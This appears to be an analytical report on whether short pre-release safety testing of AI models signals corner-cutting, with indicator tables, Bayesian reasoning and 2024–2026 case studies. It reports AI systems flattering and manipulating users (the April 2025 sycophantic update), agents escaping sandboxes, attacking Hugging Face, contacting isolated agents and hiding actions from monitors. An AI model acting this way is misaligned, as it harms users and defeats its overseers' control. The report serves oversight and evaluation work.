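Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, but TecnoAndroid wrote in mid-November that OpenAI seemed to be the first to put the idea into practice. OpenAI was the first to run a programme with several organisations and published terms. METR's earlier three-week stay at Anthropic and its reviews of the company's risk reports were useful, but they fell well short of continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic's pledge had therefore produced less by then than OpenAI's weaker arrangement.

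In late September, both companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document that includes a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. ITPro reported that OpenAI presented its pilots as part of keeping that promise.

An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to give US federal agencies access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before launch. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished the testing framework by the start of August but kept it confidential. Altman said OpenAI had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive".

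Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so a developer that allowed the full period would roughly meet the EU Code's benchmark. That would be much longer than the one-week windows that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had with two Claude models. But 30 days is the maximum under the order, and a company can allow three days or decline altogether.

Government testers may know things about weapons and cyberattacks that no private evaluator does, so the value of their access can't be measured only in days. The secrecy makes that value hard to judge. As of September, neither the government nor the companies had to publish the results or even say whether a review had taken place. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, urged the White House to release the framework.

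## What each account predicts

The corner-cutting and maturing-pipeline accounts both predict short testing periods. They differ on how much testing a developer does in that time, how it responds to bad results, and which failures people find after release. Each indicator below compares a release with earlier ones by the same developer, because developers differ too much in size and methods for a single figure to be useful across all of them.

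| Indicator | Corner-cutting account | Maturing-pipeline account |
|---|---|---|
| Tester-hours and test runs per release | Both fall, or runs rise only on old, easy tests | Runs rise, and people spend their hours writing and checking tests |
| Dropped or unfinished checks | More of them as the release date approaches | Few, with reasons written down before the results came in |
| Agreement between automated tests and expert deep dives | Experts find abilities that the automated scores missed, or nobody compares the two | Close agreement, confirmed on recent models |
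| Discovery curve when testing stops | Testers are still finding new kinds of failure | New kinds have nearly stopped appearing, even with a fresh tester or method |
| Escaped failures | Several that an existing test would have caught | Mostly kinds that nobody had a test for, with few repeats |
| Release date after bad results | Stays the same while the threshold or its wording changes | Slips, or the developer cancels the release |
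| Testing time after a rival's launch | Shrinks | Doesn't change |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Serious problems that the developer had missed | Mostly problems that the developer already knew about |
| Testing time for a new kind of model | As short as for a minor update | Longer than for a minor update |

Developers hold most of the data, and they also have the most reason to make it look good.

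| Indicator | Who holds the data | What is public | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester-hours and test runs | Developer; evaluators for their own work | Run counts in some reports, head counts rarely | Repeat cheap tests many times |
| Dropped or unfinished checks | Developer | Evaluators sometimes mention their own | Plan fewer checks, so that none go unfinished |
| Agreement with deep dives | Developer and the experts it hires | Some comparisons of AI graders with people | Compare only on easy cases or old models |
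| Discovery curve | Developer | Little; the STREAM reporting standard doesn't ask for it | Count several kinds of failure as one |
| Escaped failures | Developer, users and outside researchers | Cases the developer discloses or outsiders find | Monitor less, or call every failure unforeseeable |
| Release date after bad results | Developer | Delays to dates that were already public | Announce no dates |
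| Testing time after a rival's launch | Developer | Launch dates and some access times | Count early, minor tests as the start |
| Outside evaluators' findings | Evaluators and developer | Some outside reports | Limit what outsiders may test |
| Testing time for a new kind of model | Developer | Some access times | Call the model a minor update |

A delayed release is the hardest of these to fake because it costs the developer money. A rise in test runs is probably the easiest.

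McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM standard would fill some of the gaps. Developers following it would report the number of test runs and whether anyone compared an AI grader with human graders, but not tester-hours or abandoned checks. They would also report which results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they registered those criteria beforehand, in public or with a credible third party. A developer that had registered its criteria couldn't quietly move a threshold after seeing the score.

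### Overlap between two lists of failures

Outside evaluators' findings can also help estimate how many failures nobody has found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second. Suppose the developer found 40 kinds of failure, an outside team found 20, and 10 kinds are on both lists. Half of the outside team's findings were already on the developer's list, which suggests that the developer had found about half of an estimated 80 kinds. The two lists together contain 50, so about 30 kinds remain unfound. If the lists had shared 18 kinds, only about two would remain.

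The estimate is too low if both teams use similar methods, because they will both find the same easy failures. It also requires each team's list of failures. Charnock and colleagues describe several levels at which a developer could share its internal results, from yes-or-no statements to full reports and transcripts. OpenAI's statement that METR's findings didn't contradict its own belongs at the lowest level and doesn't show how much the two lists overlap.

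### Firefox's move to faster releases

In 2011 Mozilla cut the time between major versions of its Firefox web browser from about a year to six weeks, partly to compete with Google Chrome. In *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues analysed 312,502 runs of 1,547 mostly manual tests from 2006 to 2012.

Firefox's median number of test runs per day rose from 51 to 127. But most of the older major versions had 35,000 to 50,000 runs each, over a much longer time, while most of the newer ones had fewer than 9,000. The range of tests also narrowed, from almost 1,100 for Firefox 4 to 270 for Firefox 5 and 100 for Firefox 12. The rise in runs per day would therefore support the maturing-pipeline account, while the drop in runs per release would support the corner-cutting account.

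A Mozilla test engineer told the researchers that the team had to "cut the fat" and focus on areas prone to failure, which he considered a strength. He saw the loss of volunteer testers as the main weakness. Some 6,010 people had tested the older versions, but only 105 tested the newer ones. Mozilla often heard about problems only after a release, he said, "in effect turning our release early adopters into beta testers". The decline was somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Mozilla had moved its tests of different language versions to automated systems that the data did not cover.

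Mozilla also spent more than six weeks on each version. Each one went through three six-week stages before its public release, and each stage had about ten times as many users as the one before. A new version came out every six weeks because Mozilla worked on several at once.

### Escaped failures

An escaped failure is a problem found after release that pre-deployment testing could have found. Escaped failures are the most direct evidence of what shorter testing misses, because they don't depend on the developer's account of its own work.

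In *Understanding the Impact of Rapid Releases on Software Quality*, Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2015) compared Firefox versions from before and after the switch to rapid releases. Once they allowed for the time between releases, the number of bugs found after release hardly differed. However, the newer versions crashed sooner. Developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them, leaving harder ones for later versions. A count of escaped bugs would have missed the earlier crashes and the smaller share of bugs fixed.

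Khomh and colleagues used crashes to identify serious bugs because the severity labels in bug databases are unreliable. AI developers could similarly use events that computer logs record without human judgment, such as an agent reaching a network it shouldn't have access to. These events wouldn't cover harmful advice, which people still have to judge.

Severity shows how much an escape matters, but the reason for the escape matters more for choosing between the accounts. Escaped failures fall into roughly three groups:

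- **Caught by an existing test.** The developer skipped the test, ran it only on an earlier checkpoint or ignored the result. This is strong evidence of corner-cutting if the release date was the reason.
- **Known danger, no test.** Somebody had described the risk, but the developer hadn't built a test for it. Whether this counts as corner-cutting depends on how long the test would have taken to build and why the developer didn't wait.
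- **Unforeseen.** Nobody had thought of the failure. This supports the critics' premise about new risks, but it is weak evidence that the developer dropped anything.

An outsider could classify many failures by running the developer's original test suite on the released version of the model. If the suite detects the failure, the developer already had a test that would have caught it. This works only if the developer has kept the old suite and the old model.

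The escape rate is

E = e / (e + f)

where e is the number of failures that escaped and f is the number that testers found before release. If testers found 90 failures in one model and 10 escaped, E is 10%. If they found 180 in a more capable successor and 20 escaped, E is still 10%, although twice as many failures reached users. The rate therefore partly adjusts for newer models having more to find. A developer could lower it by recording many trivial failures before release, so a fair comparison would count only serious ones.

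### Deadlines and rivals

Research on drug approvals suggests how to look for safety testing that has been compromised to meet a release date. A 1992 law set time limits for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new drugs. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found that after the law, approvals clustered just before the deadlines, and these drugs later had more safety problems, including withdrawals and severe warnings. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines may have harmed the final stage of review, when the agency decides how to warn people about a drug's risks.

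Drugs that take until the deadline might be harder cases. Carpenter and colleagues used statistical matching to address such differences, but acknowledged the limits of observational data. The FDA had disputed an earlier version of the finding. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the agency's figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers rechecked their work and stood by it.

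A similar study of AI releases would compare models that finished testing just before their planned release dates with models that finished well before them. It would need those dates, which developers rarely publish, and many more releases than any one company makes in a year.

Written policies are a poor guide to what a developer will do when results are bad. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the best scored 34%. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Internal auditors could record whether a release date moved after a bad result. The scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its framework.

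Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors, so a developer could lower its own standard after a rival's launch without breaking its policy. Dropping a useful check to meet a release date would still be corner-cutting.

Such an effect is hard to detect from public dates because launches are so frequent. If four rivals each released a model every six weeks, at unrelated times, about 80% of a developer's releases would by chance come within two weeks after a rival's launch. A test plan that the developer shortened after a rival's announcement would be stronger evidence.

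### Updating on the evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how much each piece of evidence should change someone's mind. In its odds form it is

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if corner-cutting) / P(evidence if maturing pipeline)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio near 1 means both accounts predict the evidence about equally well, so the evidence should hardly change the odds. The probabilities below are illustrative, and each row starts from even odds between the two accounts.

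| Evidence | Probability if corner-cutting | Probability if maturing pipeline | Likelihood ratio | Resulting probability of corner-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing took 7 days | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Test runs rose fivefold over a wider range of tests | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 22% |
| A failure escaped that an existing test would have caught | 30% | 3% | 10 | 91% |
| No such failure appeared | 70% | 97% | 0.72 | 42% |

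The 7-day testing period is weak evidence of corner-cutting, because a developer with a good pipeline would often finish in a week too. The failure that testing missed is the strongest evidence, since such failures would be rare with a pipeline that worked.

If the first three facts all hold, multiplying their ratios gives odds of about 3.2 to 1, or a 76% probability of corner-cutting. Multiplying is correct only if the facts are independent under each account, and they probably aren't, because a wide rise in test runs makes an escape less likely. The percentages also assume that exactly one of the two accounts is right.

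A short testing period can be strong evidence of corner-cutting when it is too short for a necessary check. If a model is meant to work alone for two weeks and was tested for 7 days in total, nobody tested it on a full-length task. A period that short might have a probability of 60% under corner-cutting and 5% under a maturing pipeline, a likelihood ratio of 12.

### Other explanations for the same evidence

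More users find more failures. A flaw that appears once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a model's first million conversations and is almost certain to appear in its first 100 million. A fair comparison between models would count failures after the same number of conversations, much as Khomh and colleagues accounted for the time between Firefox releases.

Better reporting also makes failures look more common. *How safe are new drugs* examined drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 and found no change in the percentage that regulators eventually withdrew, about 4% overall. But reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% between 1998 and 2011, while prescriptions rose by 107%, so reports per prescription more than quadrupled. One possible explanation was less strict review before approval. The study concluded that choosing between the explanations would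 require the regulator's internal documents.

AI developers disclose selectively, which makes comparisons between companies even harder. A company that looks for failures and publishes them will look worse than one that does neither. Outsiders could avoid this by having one team test every new model for the same number of hours shortly after its release. The results wouldn't depend on how many users a model had or how open its developer was, though more capable models might still have more failures to find.

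A good record may also be luck. With the probabilities in the table, five releases in a row without such an escape would lower the probability of corner-cutting from 50% to about 16%, if the developer worked the same way each time. If only half of such failures became public, the same record would lower it to only about 32%.

### Testing the same model twice

The most direct way to find out what shorter testing misses would be to run a short and a long protocol on the same version of a model. No one seems to have published such a study of safety testing. *A2Eval* (2026), which automates tests of abilities that robots need, comes closest on speed. It cut testing time for one large model from 412.9 hours to 89.4. In a separate check, scores from its automatically built test software differed from reference scores by about 3% on average. Similar average scores wouldn't be enough to show that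 a shorter safety test is adequate, because it could still miss a rare dangerous answer.

A study could separate the effect of calendar time from the effect of extra work by assigning evaluators at random to four kinds of team:

| Team | Testers | Working days | Person-days | Automated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Short, large team | 8 | 5 | 40 | Yes |
| Long | 2 | 20 | 40 | Yes |
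| Long, manual | 2 | 20 | 40 | No |

The large short team and the long team do the same amount of work, so comparing their results would show whether calendar time itself matters. Comparing the short team with the long manual team would test the companies' main claim, that automation lets a developer finish sooner without finding fewer problems. The experiment would need several teams of each kind, since one unusually good tester could otherwise decide the result.

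Before starting, the researchers would write down what counts as a serious failure and how large a gap would matter. Judges would combine the teams' lists and rate each failure without knowing which team had found it. The developer could also train known faults into a copy of the model, so the researchers would know how many there were to find.

If the short protocol caught 50% of the planted faults and the long one caught 90%, about 17 faults for each protocol would usually be enough to reveal the difference. If they caught 80% and 90%, the study would need about 200 for each. A small study could therefore show that short testing misses a great deal, but not that the two protocols are equally good. Planted faults also resemble known failures, so the researchers would still need to compare the protocols on real failures.

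A fair comparison would need fixed testing periods, which might leave some teams short of time. After its 20 days, the long team could continue for as long as it kept finding serious problems, which would help show how much every team had missed.

A developer could run an easier form of the study with any release. The developer would launch the model on schedule but let the evaluators keep testing the same version for another two months. The evaluators would report separately what they found before and after the launch, and how they found it. Failures that became public after the launch could influence their testing, so this would be less reliable than the full study.

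Neither version could show why a developer chose the shorter protocol. Even if teams using the longer protocol found serious failures that the other teams missed, investigators would still need the developer's dated test plans and release decisions to learn whether it skipped the extra work to meet a deadline.

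## What releases from 2024 to 2026 show

Outsiders don't have developers' dated test plans, so they can apply only some of the indicators to real releases. A few release decisions are documented well enough to apply those. Most are OpenAI's, because its staff have talked to reporters and the company has publicly explained several of its mistakes.

### GPT-4o's launch in May 2024

GPT-4o, released on 13 May 2024, was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. That summer the Washington Post reported, in a story republished by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that some of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet it. The newspaper relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process". It also reported that testers fitted the framework's evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from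 employees, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began.

OpenAI said that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the team that ran the tests, also speaking anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He had seen the problem coming in April and agreed with the company's leaders that, if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team also held practice runs in the weeks before and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

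Companies schedule most product launches in advance, so the preset launch date and the launch party are weak evidence of corner-cutting. OpenAI's plan for a bad result matters more. It would have released a different version on the same day, which is much better than having no plan but would have worked only if the team had recognised an alarming result in time. The team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results. OpenAI therefore cut the time for interpreting results, a step that automation does little to speed up.

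The single week also covers only the evaluations under the framework. Outside red-teamers had been working on GPT-4o since early March, and OpenAI held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The practice runs moved work ahead of the final model, as the maturing-pipeline account would predict. But that account also implies that a new protocol should take longer the first time, and OpenAI first used this one under its tightest deadline.

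The case favours the corner-cutting account, because OpenAI's representative agreed that the launch had compressed the testing and said the team had decided not to do it again. The effect on safety is less clear, since employees expected the model to pass and nobody quoted in the story named a danger that the testers had missed.

William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. His account suggests that GPT-4o was not an isolated case, although he left before its launch. OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. METR later had a week or less with o1-preview and GPT-4.5, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI gave its own testers the extra time.

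### The sycophantic update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, less than two weeks after the Financial Times article, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

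OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mistake. The company had tested the update with automated question sets on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Staff who specialise in model behaviour also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Its safety tests mainly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

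The automated tests generally looked good, and users liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style and didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

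A longer user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings, and one change in the update was to train the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the training had pushed the model towards what the trial measured. Averages can also hide harm. If 990 users in 1,000 find the new version slightly more pleasant and it encourages the other 10 to do something reckless, the average rating goes up, and another month of the same trial would only measure the rise more precisely.

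OpenAI also tested many of the changes separately before combining them. Each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Boeing and the FAA had made a similar mistake with the 737 MAX by not assessing its changes as a whole.

Nothing in OpenAI's account points to a deadline, so the case doesn't fit the corner-cutting explanation as defined. It is one of the failures in which people had described the danger but had not built a test for it. But it counts against the maturing-pipeline explanation, which relies on experts to catch what automated tests miss. OpenAI's experts noticed a hint of the problem, but the company gave more weight to the automated tests and user ratings.

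The update also challenges the argument from small steps. OpenAI expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it didn't announce it in advance. It later wrote that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and promised that behavioural problems could block a release even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Seventeen months later, it held back GPT-6.1 Astra over the model's behaviour.

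It is hard to tell how much harm the update did in the few days it was in use. The Associated Press story *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026. They alleged that its chatbots pretended to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people and teenagers. Those allegations concern ChatGPT generally, not the update specifically. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

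### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work. The pauses differed in scope and length.

| What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of frontier models in research systems that could run code or reach the internet | From just after the attack | OpenAI lifted the pause one workload at a time |
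| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | After the attack; over by 18 August | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Longer than two weeks |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 20 September to 1 October | 11 days |
| Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Reported on 31 August | Several weeks |
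| Anthropic's pretraining (the first stage of training) of new frontier models | Reported by early December | Six weeks |

Some press accounts confused the August dates. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) described the two-week pause as still under way on 19 August. By then OpenAI had already resumed that training under tighter controls, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*. The Straits Times article, from the news agency AFP, linked the largest run to GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI later explained that the run was for future versions. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting the run, so the AFP account could make it look as though the company had resumed training a model and released it within a week.

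OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra's release while it ran more tests of the model's cyber abilities and strengthened its safeguards. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of the delay. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

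OpenAI's further tests included new ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was also worried that the results were contaminated, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. In separate expert-led assessments, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It began releasing the model two days later but limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities.

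This fits the maturing-pipeline account better than the launch of GPT-4o did. OpenAI replaced a test that was no longer useful, used experts to check the automated results and accepted the highest risk rating instead of explaining the results away. But it had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't measure the delay. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI still relied on other filters to stop the roughly one in 12 that the model didn't refuse.

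### What the restarts relied on

According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said researchers had to pause their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. If OpenAI followed this rule, each pause lasted until there was evidence that the work met the requirements.

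The evidence supporting the August restart was incomplete. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model reached the internet from a closed environment. OpenAI's monitors caught this quickly, so one of its new protections worked after another had failed.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's services, which let them escape their sandboxes and reach the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were meant to be isolated from. OpenAI told The Tribune that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). This leaves open whether agents could find one with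 more effort.

In October, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research also reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, which they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. Missing serious problems is one sign that a developer is cutting corners, though these were in security and monitoring, and no release date is known to have caused them.

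OpenAI didn't disclose the 1 October restart until 23 October. For those three weeks, outsiders couldn't judge whether 11 days had been enough, because they didn't know the pause had ended.

### Evidence setting the date, or a late correction

Tests led OpenAI to delay GPT-6 Astra and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. OpenAI also paused training in July and September, but each time in response to an escape that had already happened. It had seen warning signs since May, before the July attack.

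OpenAI acknowledged in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and hadn't applied it to all training and other model use involving tools. It also believes that safeguards already in its products would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, so it had suitable protection but wasn't applying it to the research that needed it. That looks like corner-cutting, but no release date was involved, and the extra computing that monitoring needs is at least as plausible a reason.

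The best explanation is that 2026 brought a correction, after which some release dates began to depend on evidence. OpenAI had given evidence some influence earlier, as its fallback plan for GPT-4o shows, but the schedule came first. It is too early to tell how long the correction will last. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI has since cited the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause in its case for common standards. That disadvantage is some evidence that the pause was genuine, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to make the next one shorter if its competitors don't agree to the standards.

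The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed severe or catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety, according to ETV Bharat. Neither account shows whether testing hours rose or fell.

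Anthropic's pauses are even harder to judge. In late July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, and at the end of August it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments. Stopping dangerous evaluations prevents accidents, but it also removes a source of evidence about new models. InfoCom reported that Anthropic told TechCrunch its decision to delay pretraining by six weeks was independent of any safety incidents, so that delay can't count as evidence that bad test results changed Anthropic's schedule.

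### Safety cases and stage reviews

OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of 28 September cover the alignment training, containment and monitoring of a reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting a rate at which this blocks further work. They also recommend keeping tamper-proof records of agents' actions.

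OpenAI proposed that several senior leaders review each safety case and that any of them be able to stop the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This could change incentives more than a written policy does, because a manager who rushed a safety case to stay on schedule could be penalized for it.

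If three reviewers each had an independent 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw, the chance that at least one noticed it would be about 94%. But they would all read the same document, so all three could easily miss a danger that its writers hadn't thought of.

By November, OpenAI had built part of this requirement into its software. Its Control Room system gives each research job an identification number and can stop the job's output within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explained in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. A researcher in a hurry can't easily skip this check, but the software can't determine whether the safety case should have been approved.

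The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November go further, with separate stages for research, use by employees and public release. A model's first use inside the company therefore also has to wait for a review.

OpenAI wrote that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording lets the company choose which decisions are reviewed, a weakness that Stelling and colleagues also found in many developers' frameworks. Neither document sets a minimum testing time. A developer could satisfy both with a three-day final test if its reviewers accepted the evidence. That is reasonable only if the reviewers are willing to reject it.

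### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The state alleges that OpenAI's testing was unsafe and that its promises about safety misled the public. It also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. No court has ruled on these claims.

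CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies* reported that Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". According to the complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) noted that these were cases the company had reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks.

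The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents OpenAI ran and what it counted as a loss of control. Eighty incidents would be a rate of one in 100 if there were 8,000 runs, but less than one in 10,000 if there were a million. The incidents may also differ greatly in severity. OpenAI has separately told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that figure can't be compared directly with the number of incidents because one incident can affect several organisations.

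A higher count could also reflect better reporting, because OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July. But the count could still be too low. OpenAI and other developers often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA. Bonta's office says the full scope is unknown because OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions, the Los Angeles Times reported.

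OpenAI says the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. That may be fair, but it wouldn't show that the company's own precautions were adequate. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, also told the Associated Press that the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards.

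The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000 per defendant, so the other remedies would probably matter more.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI bears only indirectly on how long pre-deployment testing should take. Even if the state proves that OpenAI tested dangerous models without proper oversight, those tests might have lasted for months. To show that haste caused the poor oversight, the state would need evidence that staff skipped a precaution to keep to a schedule. But the lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over its dated test plans and release decisions.

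### Tally by case

The table includes four releases discussed in earlier sections.

| Case | What happened | Account it favours | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week of framework tests before a date already set | Corner-cutting, mainly in the time for interpretation | Whether more time would have revealed a danger |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | OpenAI published no system card | Too thin to judge | The test results |
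| o3, April 2025 | Some testers reported having only days; METR's work lasted 15 days | Too thin to judge | How much OpenAI tested, and which checks it dropped |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings outweighed experts' doubts | Neither; OpenAI lacked a test and misjudged the evidence | Whether a deadline played any part |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo gave no formal assessment because new experiments would take too long | Too thin to judge | How long the experiments would have taken |
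| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Cyber test results delayed the release | Mostly maturing pipeline | The original release date |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Tests found worse behaviour and OpenAI cancelled the release | Mostly maturing pipeline | How long the tests took |
| OpenAI's training pauses, 2026 | OpenAI stopped work after escapes and restarted it after repairs | Neither directly; they concern training | Independent checks of the repairs |
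| Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Several weeks for some tests and training, and six weeks for pretraining | Too thin to judge | Whether any release date moved |
| California's suit, November 2026 | The state alleges inadequate safeguards and a culture of haste | Too thin to judge; no court has ruled | Internal test plans and release decisions |

Of the seven releases, one supports the corner-cutting account, two mostly support the maturing-pipeline account, one fits neither and three have too little evidence to judge. These proportions don't show how common corner-cutting is, because the cases became public only when somebody complained, something failed or the company wanted to explain a delay. Outsiders would probably never hear about rushed testing that led to no visible problem, or about a fast pipeline that worked as intended.
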